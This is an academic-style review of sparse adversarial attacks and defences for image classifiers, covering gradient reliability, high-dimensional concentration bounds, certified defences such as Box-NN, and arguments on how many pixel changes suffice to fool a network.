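The sign of the gradient, which determines the recommended colour, is more reliable than its size on most networks. Choosing a colour takes only three signs at one pixel, while choosing a location means ranking 1,024 or 50,176 pixels. On ImageNet the gradient is also much better at identifying which of the already changed pixels contribute least. That advantage is less consistent on CIFAR-10, and on the two networks trained against sparse attacks the gradient does not help with any of these choices.

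The pixels with the strongest gradients can be the most misleading. On one ImageNet ResNet-18 trained against dense attacks, the gradient predicted that adding a pixel from the top 0.1% would lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.020. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the top-ranked pixels did lower the margin, but only by a fifth or a sixth of the predicted amount. The linear criterion is therefore unreliable where it predicts the greatest advantage for a sparse attack. On these ImageNet networks, a few pixels have predicted effects far above the rest, but much of that apparent influence disappears when the pixels are changed fully.

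The measurements were taken after the search had found the easy improvements, and only on images the attack had not yet succeeded on, so they don't show how reliable the gradient is on an unaltered photograph. The gradient was more useful earlier in the search. On the nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against dense attacks, gradient-guided swaps succeeded 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as random ones before step 100, and 2.1 to 4.6 times as often before step 1,000.

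The linear account still holds in part. When the search added one pixel and removed another, the combined effect was close to the sum of the two separate effects, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. Most of the linear account's error therefore comes from the size of each change, not from interactions between changes. If the effects are measured instead of estimated from gradients, a sparse attack can still be described locally as the sum of a few large contributions, although the test covered only pairs of changes.

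### A rougher loss surface

The same difficulty affects training. When a network trains against an attack, a slight change to its parameters can change which perturbation is worst. Under a dense limit, the old and new perturbations remain fairly close because every feature stays within ε of its original value. But the worst perturbation under a sparse limit can shift to a completely different set of pixels, which can abruptly change the training gradient.

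*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* bounds the size of that jump by a quantity that grows with the distance between the two perturbations. For the training limits common on CIFAR-10, its formulas allow Euclidean distances of up to 26.8 under L0, 6.9 under L1, 3.5 under L-infinity and 1 under L2. The L0 figure assumes a training limit of 120 pixels, which is this large because networks trained on larger sparse changes resist smaller ones better. With a limit of 20 pixels, the figure would be 11.

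The paper also measured the curvature of the training loss, meaning how sharply its slope changes as the parameters change. It was greater for L0 training than for the other three, even when the sparse attack changed only one pixel. The distance bound alone cannot explain the one-pixel result, because two one-pixel perturbations can be at most 2.4 apart, which is less than the 3.5 possible under L-infinity.

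Another test in the paper compared the parameter gradients from a quick one-step attack and a thorough attack on the same images. The gradients differed by 15.8 on average for one-pixel attacks and by less than 0.001 for each of the other three limits. Some of this gap may reflect a failure of training rather than sparsity itself. The L0 network had trained on one-step attacks, which left networks with 0% robust accuracy at larger budgets, while the networks for the other limits had not failed in this way.

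Those failures do show how much the choice of pixels matters. A few large changes can do as much as many small ones, but most sets of a few large changes do not. One network trained on one-step attacks of 20 pixels classified 90.4% of images correctly under that attack and none under Sparse-AutoAttack. Scaling down the one-step changes did not reveal the weakness, since accuracy never fell below 69.1%. Sparse-AutoAttack succeeded by changing almost entirely different pixels from the one-step attack.

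### One extreme value in a sum

A single extreme value can change a sum or an average by any amount, but it barely moves a median. A linear score and the first step of most neural networks are both sums, so they have the same weakness.

*Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) proposes a remedy called the truncated inner product. It multiplies each feature by its weight, sorts the n products, drops the k largest and the k smallest, and adds up the rest. Suppose the products are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The ordinary sum is 2.8, and dropping one value from each end leaves 2.0. If an attacker changes the 0.4 to −9, the ordinary sum becomes −6.6, which flips the sign and therefore the classifier's answer. The truncated sum leaves out the −9 and the 0.7, so it falls only to 1.7.

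This works for any k changes. If an altered product survives the cut, at least k products are larger and at least k are smaller. The attacker controls at most k − 1 others, so at least one unaltered product lies on each side of it. However extreme the attacker's values are, the products that survive the cut stay within the range of the unaltered ones.

*Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* proves that this is close to the best possible defence in a simple setting, where two classes have opposite average values and each feature has independent random noise. If the weights are well chosen, the number of changed features a truncated classifier can tolerate grows as nearly the same power of n, the total number of features, as it does for the best possible classifier. The two numbers could still differ by a sizeable constant or logarithmic factor.

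Suppose that, in that setting, all 3,072 features are equally informative and the best classifier has a 15.9% error rate without an attack. An attacker who can change about 445 features can then raise any classifier's error rate to at least 37.5%, according to a lower bound in the same paper. Spreading the evidence evenly across features helps, but each feature is then only weakly informative, so a minority of extreme values can outweigh the rest.

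In image classifiers, the limited range of pixel values already caps the effect of each feature at |w_i|. Truncation helps most when a few weights are large, which is also when the sparse attack does better under the linear criterion. But even when there is no attack, truncation discards 2k products, which may carry the strongest evidence. It also does little against dense attacks, because they shift the remaining products too.

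The paper extends the method to neural networks by truncating the sums in the first layer, so that extreme values do not spread to later layers, and combines it with adversarial training. It also reports that adversarial training alone fails against sparse attacks, but later results show that this is not always true. One of the networks that Zhong and Liu trained against their sparse attack, without truncation, still classified 56.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under 20-pixel attacks by both Sparse-AutoAttack and GRS.

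### Does an attack need to concentrate its changes?

An L1 limit allows a direct test because it fixes the total change and lets the attacker decide how to divide it among features. For a linear score, an attacker with a total of 4 does best by moving the four features with the largest weights across their full range of 1. If no feature may change by more than c, the attacker must spread the same total over at least 4/c features, including some with smaller weights. This weakens the attack only slightly if those weights are nearly as large as the top four, and even a much weaker attack can succeed if the margin is thin enough.

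Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran this test with three L1 attacks on six ordinary networks, giving 18 combinations. The total change was 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet. They capped the change to any single feature at values from 64/255 down to 2/255, then picked the tightest cap for each combination that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success.

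The chosen caps were all 32/255 or less. With them, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest change to any feature fell by a median of 80%. The selection rule guaranteed at least 95% of the success, so the finding is that such tight caps could meet the rule. A cap of 2/255 was enough for two of the three attacks on one CIFAR-100 network. Under that cap, a total change of 4 has to cover at least 510 features.

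Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attacks with exactly the total change that each successful capped attack had used, so the capped attacks did not differ simply by making smaller changes overall. For one attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the cap lowered the median largest change from 0.457 to 0.016. It also raised the effective number of changed features, a measure that gives less weight to small changes, from 215 to 1,770.

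However, the attack has to take the cap into account during its search. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, one attack succeeded on 91.9% of images when it searched within a cap of 16/255, but on only 3.8% when the researchers ran it uncapped and clipped its perturbations to the same cap afterward. Clipping removes most of the change, whereas a new search can move it to other features.

The uncapped attacks were imperfect baselines. On an ImageNet vision transformer, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, even though the uncapped version could have used any perturbation the cap allowed. Relative to the 78.8% success rate, the tightest cap that met the rule kept 85% of the attack's success, not the reported 106%. The uncapped attacks on CIFAR-10 were better baselines, with success rates within three percentage points of a standard ensemble of L1 attacks.

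Networks trained against L-infinity attacks behaved differently. On two such transformers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, the strongest L1 attack tested kept less than 95% of its success under every cap. This fits the linear account, in which training against small changes everywhere leaves an attack less to gain from spreading its perturbation out and more to gain from concentrating it.

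For ordinary networks, then, an attacker with a fixed total change does not need to concentrate it, because many features are useful enough to spread it across. Sparse and dense attacks are two ends of a range of perturbations that succeed. A limit on the number of pixels makes large changes necessary because the attacker can no longer spread the change widely. If each change were also capped at 32/255, an attacker with 20 pixels could make a total change of at most 7.5, compared with 60 without the cap. With five pixels, the maximum would fall from 15 to 1.9. Shirian and colleagues did not test limits on both the number of pixels and the size of each change, so their results don't show how far the smallest pixel counts depend on using the full range of colours.

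## Does high-dimensional geometry make sparse adversarial examples unavoidable?

Sparse attacks defeat the networks that researchers have tested, but a better classifier might resist them. Several theorists have argued that no classifier can resist them fully, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost every point lies close to any set that is not very small, a property called concentration of measure. The proofs hold for inputs whose features vary independently, unlike the pixels in a photograph. Real networks also fail after far fewer changes than the proofs allow.

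### Two classifiers on a cube

The simplest setting is the Boolean cube, which contains every input whose n features are each 0 or 1, all equally likely. A classifier that computes parity, meaning whether the number of ones is odd or even, is as fragile as a classifier can be, because changing any one feature of any input flips its output.

Another classifier reports whether most of the features are ones. An input made up entirely of ones would take about n/2 changes to flip, but such inputs are extremely rare. The number of ones in a random input averages n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2, so most inputs lie only slightly to one side of the boundary. Multiplying that standard deviation by √(2/π) gives the average distance:

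average number of changes needed ≈ √(n / 2π)

For 3,072 features, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 22 changes, or 0.7% of the input.

No other classifier that divides the cube into two equal halves does better on average. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which sets have the fewest close neighbours. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) applies the inequality to the set of inputs a classifier gets wrong. It proves that if the error rate stays fixed as n grows, the average number of changes needed to cause an error is at most proportional to √n. Geometry therefore limits how robust a classifier on the cube can be, but some classifiers, such as parity, fall far below that limit.

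Changing an input can also change its correct label. If the correct label is the parity of the input, for example, changing one feature changes both the label and the parity classifier's answer, so the classifier is still right. Many of the theorems therefore count the changes needed to reach the error region, which is the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The distinction between a changed answer and a wrong one rarely matters for photographs, because altering a few pixels doesn't change the correct label. Because these theorems measure the distance to the error region, they apply only to classifiers that already make some mistakes.

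### From a few errors to errors almost everywhere

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended such results from particular spaces, such as spheres and the Boolean cube, to any space with concentration of measure. The case that matters for sparse attacks is a product distribution under Hamming distance. In a product distribution, each feature takes its value independently of the others. If S is a set of inputs with probability μ(S), a lemma due to the mathematician Michel Talagrand gives

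probability of lying within b changes of S ≥ 1 − exp(−b²/n) / μ(S)

Let S be the error region of a classifier with a 1% error rate, so that μ(S) = 0.01. At least half of all inputs lie within b changes of an error once the subtracted term is no more than 0.5:

exp(−b²/n) ≤ 0.5 × 0.01

b² ≥ n × ln 200

b ≥ √(5.3n)

The same calculation with 0.01 in place of 0.5 gives the number of changes that reaches 99% of inputs.

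| Input size | Features | Changes to reach half of inputs | Share of features | Changes to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 64 | 8.2% | 85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.2% | 168 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 893 | 0.6% | 1,177 |

The number of changes grows only with √n, so larger inputs need a smaller share of their features changed. Making the classifier more accurate helps little. With an error rate of one in a million, the number of changes for a CIFAR-sized input rises only from 128 to 211.

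Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody give a short proof that a 1% error region can be near half of all inputs. Suppose that at least half of the inputs were more than b changes away from any error. These safe inputs would form a large set, so by concentration more than 99% of all inputs would lie within b changes of a safe one. Errors make up 1% of inputs, so at least one error would lie within b changes of a safe input, which contradicts the definition of a safe input.

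The lemma is also somewhat loose. On the Boolean cube, the hardest 1% error region to reach is the 1% of inputs with the most ones, and half of all CIFAR-sized inputs lie within about 64 changes of it, compared with the lemma's bound of 128.

The lemma still holds if each pixel, with all three of its colour channels, counts as a single unit. Pixels must then be independent of each other, but the channels within a pixel need not be. Changing 74 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, or 516 of the 50,176 in an ImageNet image, is then enough to reach half of all inputs.

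### A theorem for images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a version for inputs whose features can take any value between 0 and 1. These inputs fill the unit cube, and a classifier divides the cube into one region per class. Take a class whose region covers no more than half of the cube, and draw a random image from that class. With probability at least

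1 − 2U × exp(−k²/n)

the classifier either gets the image wrong already or will get it wrong after some change to at most k features. Here U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has a density of 1.

The size condition is mild because at most one class can cover more than half of the cube. The theorem also holds for a classifier that makes no mistakes on unperturbed inputs, because the regions of the other classes, which together cover at least half of the cube, take the place of the error region.

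The condition on density is much more restrictive. If a class is spread evenly over the cube, 128 changes are enough for 99% of CIFAR-sized images. If every feature of the class instead stays within half of its range, the class fills only 1/2ⁿ of the cube. U is then at least 2ⁿ, and the theorem guarantees nothing until k reaches about 2,558 of the 3,072 features. If every feature stays within 37% of its range, the theorem guarantees nothing for any k. Shafahi and colleagues also prove a weaker result, which shows only that some image in the class is vulnerable. For sparse changes, this result applies once k reaches √(n ln 2 / 2), or 33 features for a CIFAR-sized image.

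They discuss several ways real classifiers might escape the theorem. Natural images may lie on a thin surface inside the cube, which would make U infinite. Adding a little random noise to every image thickens the surface and makes U finite, though U can still be enormous. A classifier could also label most of the cube "don't know", but an attacker could then push images into that region and make the classifier useless. Adversarial examples might also exist but take too long to find.

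Geometry also limits sparse and dense robustness differently in the unit cube. Consider inputs of 3,072 random values between 0 and 1, and a classifier that checks only whether the first value is above 0.5. A dense change of 8/255 flips its answer only on the 6% of inputs whose first value is very close to 0.5, while changing that one value freely can flip every input. A classifier that checks whether most of the values are above 0.5 has the opposite weakness. A sparse attacker has to change about 22 values on average, but a dense change of 8/255 can push about 96 values across 0.5 in the attacker's chosen direction, enough to flip nearly every input.

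This is why Shafahi and colleagues' guarantee for L-infinity changes on the cube is weak. Classifiers like the first one resist small dense changes on evenly spread data, so no theorem can rule them out. Under Hamming distance, however, every classifier that divides the cube evenly can be fooled by changing on the order of √n coordinates.

### Can an attacker find the changes?

These theorems show that a nearby error exists but not how to find it. Trying every set of 128 features would take an attacker too long, so a classifier might still have been safe in practice.

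Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, ruled this out for product distributions with a polynomial-time attack, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For each feature in turn, the attack estimates the probability that the input will end up in the error region if all later features are random. If some value would raise that probability by at least about 1/√n, the attack uses that value. Otherwise, it keeps the original value unless that value would lower the probability, in which case it picks one that doesn't. Each large increase brings the probability closer to 1, so the attack needs only about √n changes.

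The constant in front of √n is large, however. Raising the error rate from μ to ρ takes an average of at most

(2/μ) × √(n × ln(2 / (1 − ρ)))

changes. Going from 1% to 50% on a CIFAR-sized input gives about 13,000 changes, more than four times the number of features, so the guarantee is empty. For an ImageNet-sized input it gives about 91,000 changes, or 61% of the features.

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, removed the factor of 1/μ. Their algorithm also runs in polynomial time, and the number of changes it makes matches the existence bound up to a constant factor, even for classifiers with very low error rates. This is consistent with the proof that finding the smallest set of changes is NP-complete, because the algorithm finds a set of order √n for most random inputs, which may be much larger than the smallest one.

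The algorithm has to be able to draw new random inputs and check whether any input is an error, which requires the true labels. Etesami and colleagues also prove that some simpler methods can take exponentially long, including one that tests only inputs close enough to the original to be acceptable answers. Practical attacks such as Sparse-RS work this way, never changing more than k pixels, yet they succeed within thousands of steps. Unlike the methods in the proof, they can use changes in the classifier's scores as well as whether its answer is wrong. Their speed also suggests that errors in real networks are much easier to reach than in the theory's worst case.

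### Why the bound does not explain real attacks

If each pixel counts as one unit, the product bound guarantees that changing 74 pixels is enough to flip the classification of half of CIFAR-sized inputs, and changing 516 is enough for half of ImageNet-sized ones. In the tests described earlier, changing three pixels on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet flipped more than three quarters of the images that ordinary networks had classified correctly. Both counts are about one twenty-fifth of the number given by the bound.

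The counts are consistent with the bound, which is only a number of changes that is always enough. But the bound applies to every classifier, including the best possible one, so it cannot explain why a particular network fails after far fewer changes. Parity and majority are subject to the same geometry, yet parity needs a single change and majority needs 22. The rest of the gap must come from how networks use their inputs.

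The bound also assumes that pixels are independent, as in television static. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and even distant pixels tend to be bright or dark together.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on the darkest 5% of images and right on all others. Changing 60 features of a CIFAR-10 image lowers its average brightness by at most 2% of the full range. If the images are random static, their average brightness has a standard deviation of only 0.5%, because the deviations of thousands of independent values nearly cancel out. A 2% shift is enough to put about 98% of these images below the original 5% cutoff. Photographs vary far more in brightness, from night scenes to snow, so the same change pushes only those already close to the cutoff below it.

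Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody leave open whether real images are concentrated, but they mention a possible way around the independence assumption. Suppose a smooth function generates images from lists of independent random numbers. Similar lists would then produce similar images, so a result about the lists could carry over to the images. This may work for dense attacks, but it helps little with sparse ones, because changing one number in a list can alter every pixel.

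### Measuring concentration in real datasets

Whether geometry forces errors on real images depends on how quickly a set of images grows when it is expanded to include every image within an attack's range. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general method for estimating this growth, known as concentration, from data. The method searches for an error region that contains at least a chosen share of images but has as few other images as possible within the attack's range. If few other images are within range of that region, a classifier that errs only there would be robust, so concentration alone does not rule out robustness.

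For L-infinity attacks, they covered the densest clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. On CIFAR-10, they found a region that held 5.9% of test images and grew to 18.1% when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255. A larger region, closer in size to the ordinary error rate of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, grew from 14.2% to 29.2%. That network had an error rate of 53% under attack.

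Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched for error regions with a single flat boundary and found some that grew much less. Their CIFAR-10 region grew only from 5.2% to 6.3% under the same attack. On artificial Gaussian data, where the exact answer is 84.13%, their method gave 84.18%, while the earlier method could not find any useful region.

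The new estimates also changed the conclusion for MNIST. With changes of up to 0.3, the earlier method had put the lowest possible error rate under attack at about 8.3%. Mądry and colleagues' network had an error rate of 10.7%, so it looked nearly as robust as the data allowed. Prescott and colleagues, however, found a region that grew from 1.25% to only 1.75%.

These results are strong evidence that concentration is not the main reason image classifiers fail under dense attacks, but they do not show that anyone can train a classifier with such a favorable error region. The method also treats any set of images as a possible error region, whatever their labels, but *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the labels are essential for finding the true limits.

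Both teams measured only dense changes, so their figures do not directly settle the question for sparse ones. The figures would carry over for some flat boundaries. If the boundary gives every feature equal weight, as in the brightness example, changing 96 features across their full range moves an image no further towards the boundary than a dense change of 8/255. But a sparse attacker could reach the boundary from much further away if a few features carry most of the weight.

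### Classes confined to small regions

In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) ask what data must look like for a classifier robust to sparse perturbations to exist. They call a class localized if nearly all of its examples lie in a region that takes up a very small share of the cube's volume. Natural photographs seem to be localized, since random pixel values almost never produce one.

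Their first theorem says that localization is necessary. If a classifier has an error rate of at most δ under changes to k features, at least one class must have a share of at least 1 − δ of its examples in a region of volume at most

C × exp(−k²/n)

where C is 1 divided by the share of the cube that the classifier assigns to other classes. For small k this demands very little. Take a CIFAR-sized problem with 60 changed features, and a class that covers half of the cube. Then C is 2 and the volume limit is 62%, which the class satisfies already. The condition only becomes demanding when k is several times √n.

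Localization is not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small region. The second theorem therefore adds a condition on the distance between classes. Suppose each class has a region that holds at least 1 − δ of its examples, and at most a fraction γ of the class's examples lie within 2k feature changes of another class's region. Then some classifier has an error rate of at most δ + γ under any change to k features.

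The proof constructs the classifier, which assigns an input to a class if the input is within k changes of that class's region and not within k changes of any other. An attacker who starts inside one region and makes k changes stays within k changes of it. The altered image can be within k changes of another class's region only if the original was within 2k changes of that region, and only a share γ of images are.

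Pal and colleagues point out that Shafahi and colleagues' theorem gives no useful bound for many datasets of this kind. In a simple case, every feature is between 0 and 0.3 in one class and between 0.7 and 1 in the other. A classifier that checks whether most features are above 0.5 separates the classes perfectly, and with 3,072 features it stays correct after any 1,535 of them are changed. On evenly spread data, the same classifier fails after about 22 changes on average. Both cases have the same classifier and number of dimensions, so the difference comes entirely from the data.

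The paper turns this idea into a classifier called Box-NN, which stores a set of labelled boxes. Each box sets a range of allowed values for every feature. The distance from an image to a box is the number of features that fall outside their ranges, and Box-NN gives the image the label of the nearest box.

This makes robustness easy to prove. Suppose an image has five features outside the nearest "3" box and 35 outside the nearest box with any other label. Changing one feature can raise the first count by at most one and lower the second by at most one, so the gap of 30 shrinks by at most two. Changing fewer than 15 features therefore cannot alter the answer.

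Pal and colleagues train Box-NN by placing boxes around randomly chosen training images and adjusting the boxes' edges by gradient descent. Counting the features that fall outside their ranges gives no useful gradient, so they replace the count with the total distance by which features fall outside. They compare methods by median certified radius, the largest number of changed pixels at which a method can still guarantee correct answers on at least half of the test images.

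| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Box-NN | 13 | 22 |
| Best earlier method compared | 12 | 16 |

Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The earlier methods all take votes over partly hidden copies of the image, as randomized ablation does. Box-NN outperforms them at larger budgets, but some of them guarantee more correct answers when the attacker can change only a few pixels.

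The MNIST result also shows that the limits on robustness in the Boolean cube need not apply to real data. For random binary inputs with 784 features, no classifier with equally sized classes could have a median radius above about 10. Box-NN's guarantee of 13 is possible because handwritten digits occupy a small and fairly well separated part of the space.

Pal and colleagues give no results for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and they report that boxes become harder to train on more complicated images. They argue that ImageNet must also be localized, because people still recognise its photographs after a few pixels have changed. This is a reasonable argument that a robust classifier exists, but it doesn't show how to build one. Applying the second theorem to ImageNet would require knowing how many pixels separate its classes, which nobody has measured.

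### Do pixel counts grow with √n?

ImageNet images have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, so if the number of changes needed grew in proportion to √n, where n is the number of pixels, it would be seven times as large for ImageNet. The increase from three pixels to 20 is a factor of 6.7, which appears to confirm this scaling.

Other measurements on the same two datasets disagree. The median number of features that *σ-zero* changes is five for both. For the VGG networks that Césaire and colleagues tested, the median rises about fourfold, from 6 to 25 features, and the budget needed to flip every image rises tenfold, from 7 to 70 pixels. That budget rises twentyfold when the target class is random. Any pair of counts fits some power of n, and these pairs would give powers from 0 to 0.77.

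The two datasets also differ in their number of classes, and the networks trained on them differ in depth and accuracy. Attacks may also miss the true minimum by different amounts on each dataset. Any combination of these differences could produce a match with √n.

Experiments that hold more of these factors constant suggest that the data matter more than the number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits to 56×56 pixels, giving them 3,136 features, close to CIFAR-10's 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 classifier was far more vulnerable to L2 attacks, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which makes them less tightly concentrated in the cube.

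They also proved that enlarging digits by repeating pixels does not make the best possible classifier more vulnerable if the L2 limit grows in proportion to the image's side length. But ordinary networks became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which points to a weakness in training rather than a geometric limit.

Enlarging an image can make sparse attacks harder by more than √n scaling would suggest. If each pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture becomes a 7×7 block, a classifier can first replace every block with its median colour in each channel. An attacker then has to change at least 25 of the 49 pixels in a block to alter one original pixel, so the number of changes needed rises at least 25-fold, whereas √n scaling would give a sevenfold increase.

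## Can changing about as many inputs as there are classes always be enough?

The bounds from concentration of measure grow with the size of the input. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) argues instead that changing about m features of any input is typically enough to make a network with m classes assign it to any class the attacker chooses. For ten classes, that means about ten features, however large the image. The argument lets features take any value, and it no longer holds once pixels must stay between black and white.

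### Crossing hyperplanes

The paper starts with a simpler setting, in which m hyperplanes (flat boundaries) cut the input space into cells. Each hyperplane has a linear expression that is positive on one side and negative on the other, so m signs identify a cell. Twenty hyperplanes can create 2²⁰ cells, or about a million, and a classifier could give each cell its own label.

Raising one coordinate by 1 changes each of the m expressions by a fixed amount, so every coordinate has a list of m effects. Shamir and colleagues prove that changing k coordinates is enough to reach a target cell if some weighted sum of those coordinates' lists has the same signs as the cell. The attacker changes each coordinate in proportion to its weight and keeps scaling up the changes. Expressions that already have the right sign keep it, and the others eventually switch.

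If the hyperplanes are random, a single coordinate has the right 20 signs with a probability of about one in a million, so the attacker needs roughly a million coordinates to choose from. With two coordinates, the attacker can vary the ratio between the changes to produce 40 different sign patterns from each pair. An input with 250 coordinates has 31,125 pairs, which give about 1.2 million patterns, slightly more than the number of possible patterns of 20 signs.

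However, many of these patterns coincide. In a test with 250 dimensions, the pairs covered only about 35% of the possible patterns, although coverage rose quickly towards 100% in higher dimensions. So changing two coordinates is usually enough only somewhat above 250 dimensions. By the same rough count, changing three coordinates would start to be enough at about 27 dimensions.

These results are about typical hyperplanes. If every coordinate is below 1 in one cell and above 2 in another, moving between them requires changing all n coordinates. Defining those two cells takes 2n hyperplanes, which for an image is far more than 20.

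### Following a path through the scores

The argument for neural networks relies on ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning it behaves like one linear function until a unit switches on or off, and then like another. Suppose an attacker wants the network to classify an image x of a 7 as a 3, and has another image y that the network already classifies as a 3.

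1. Draw a straight line from x to y and record the network's m class scores along it. The scores trace a path of straight segments from the scores of x to those of y.
2. Choose m features of x that may change, and freeze the rest.
3. Near the current image, an m×m matrix converts changes in the free features into changes in the scores. Invert it to find the feature changes that move the scores along the path.
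4. Make those changes until the path bends or a ReLU switches, then compute the new matrix and continue until the scores equal those of y.

As an example of the third step, take two classes and two free features. Each unit of the first feature adds 2 to the first score and 1 to the second, and each unit of the second feature adds 1 and 3. To lower the first score by 0.1 and raise the second by 0.2, the attacker lowers the first feature by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. Controlling m scores means solving m equations, which takes m unknowns and therefore m free features. Since each class has one score, the number of features needed is about the number of classes.

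The final image differs from x in at most m features, yet the network gives it exactly the same scores as y. The image y may differ from x in every feature. It only supplies a path of scores that the network can produce.

The search may take thousands of steps, but every step changes the same features, so the L0 distance never exceeds m. The network classifies only the final image, so the intermediate ones don't matter. The argument doesn't limit how far the features move in L2 distance, because small steps can add up. For example, 10,000 steps of length 0.01 in the same direction cover a distance of 100.

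### Getting stuck at a boundary

A ReLU boundary can block the search. For example, a single score might rise as a pixel brightens to 0.6, where the boundary lies, and then fall. An attacker who needs a score above the peak brightens the pixel past 0.6, but the slope there points back towards 0.6. Following the slope from either side therefore leads back to the boundary.

Shamir and colleagues get around this by letting the attacker change one more feature. With m + 1 unknowns and m equations, each step has a line of solutions, part of which lies beyond the boundary. In the example, the attacker can brighten the first pixel past 0.6 and use a second pixel to make up the lost score.

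The search would also stop if the local matrix had no inverse. The paper dismisses this case because a random matrix is almost never singular, but random weights alone do not rule it out. Inactive ReLUs output zero, so the matrix is singular whenever all signals go through a layer with fewer than m active units.

The search could also fail by taking ever smaller steps and converging to a point partway along the path. In practice, Shamir and colleagues use the extra feature to try random detours, but they leave open whether a search can always avoid this failure. Their claim that m + 1 features are enough is therefore a well-motivated conjecture about typical networks.

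### Eleven pixels on MNIST

They tested the algorithm on a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, which classified 95.72% of MNIST test digits correctly. They let it change only the 11 pixels whose brightness varied most across the training images, and ran 1,000 randomised searches of at most 2,000 steps each. Many searches failed, but the successful ones made the network classify a 7 as each of the other digits by changing the same 11 of the 784 pixels. When the target was a 3, all ten of the network's scores matched those for the target image to two decimal places. When it could change only 10 pixels, the algorithm found no adversarial examples.

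This confirms that the path-following method can work on a trained network, but it is much weaker evidence that 11 pixels is a threshold. One algorithm failed with 10 pixels, but it tries to match every score, while an attacker only needs the target class to score highest. The theory also allows any choice of pixels, whereas the experiment used those that vary most. The algorithm doesn't keep the changed pixels' values between black and white.

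### When pixel values have limits

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) gives a simple example of why the missing limit matters. The example is a linear classifier with d inputs between −1 and 1, a score of at least 1, and no weight larger than 1/√d. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and the largest possible weight is 0.018. Moving one input across its whole range lowers the score by at most 0.036, so at least 28 inputs must change to bring the score to zero.

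Three changes are enough for this two-class problem, as the class-count argument implies, but only if at least one of the three inputs moves by more than 18, when its full legal range is only 2. If the inputs stay within that range, the number of changes needed grows with √d, even though the number of classes stays the same.

Some piecewise linear classifiers resist a few changes of any size. A ReLU network can compute the larger of two numbers a and b as a + ReLU(b − a), so it can sort its inputs and find their median. It can then separate the two well-spaced classes described earlier by checking whether the median is above 0.5. This classifier stays correct even if an attacker changes any 1,535 of the 3,072 features to any values. Only the middle values affect the median, so the local matrix is singular and the path-following method cannot start. Small random changes to the weights would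 usually make the matrix invertible, but the attacker might then have to change the features by enormous amounts.

Pal and colleagues' Box-NN shows that such resistance is possible on real images with ten classes. Its median guarantee of 13 pixels on MNIST exceeds the predicted 11 and holds even when pixel values can go outside the legal range. The 2019 argument does not cover Box-NN, however, because Box-NN does not compute a continuous piecewise linear score. These examples show that changing about as many inputs as there are classes is not always enough.

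Shamir and colleagues recognised the problem of pixel ranges and suggested changing more features by smaller amounts. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured this trade-off by letting a dense attack change only a random subset of features. For an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an L-infinity limit of ε, the success rate depended almost entirely on

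ε × (number of free features / n)

An attacker who can change only a tenth as many features therefore needs ten times the limit on the change to each feature to succeed as often. This trade-off has an end, because a pixel value can change by at most 1. If the rule held up to that point, changing 11 random features of a CIFAR-10 image across their whole range would be about as effective as a dense attack with a limit of 0.9/255.

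The choice of features also matters more than the 2019 argument suggests. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that an attacker who can only move at right angles to the gradient gets no closer to a linear classifier's boundary. Eleven random directions in a 3,072-dimensional space typically capture only about 6% of the gradient's length. Sparse attacks do much better by searching for influential pixels, whereas the 2019 method makes up for a poor choice by changing the pixel values more.

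### Comparing the prediction with measured counts

The argument concerns targeted attacks, so the closest comparison is with Césaire and colleagues' budgets for random targets, which are 25 to 30 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 500 to 1,000 on ImageNet. The class-count prediction is 11 features for CIFAR-10 and 1,001 for ImageNet. Since each pixel has three color values, these could fit in 4 and 334 pixels.

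The measured budgets are larger, as expected when pixels must stay within their range, but they also cover the hardest image in each test and are only upper bounds. Between the two datasets, the number of classes rises 100-fold and the budgets rise 20- to 33-fold. This seems to partly support the theory, but the comparison can't separate the effect of class count from that of image size, because the ImageNet photographs also have at least 49 times as many pixels.

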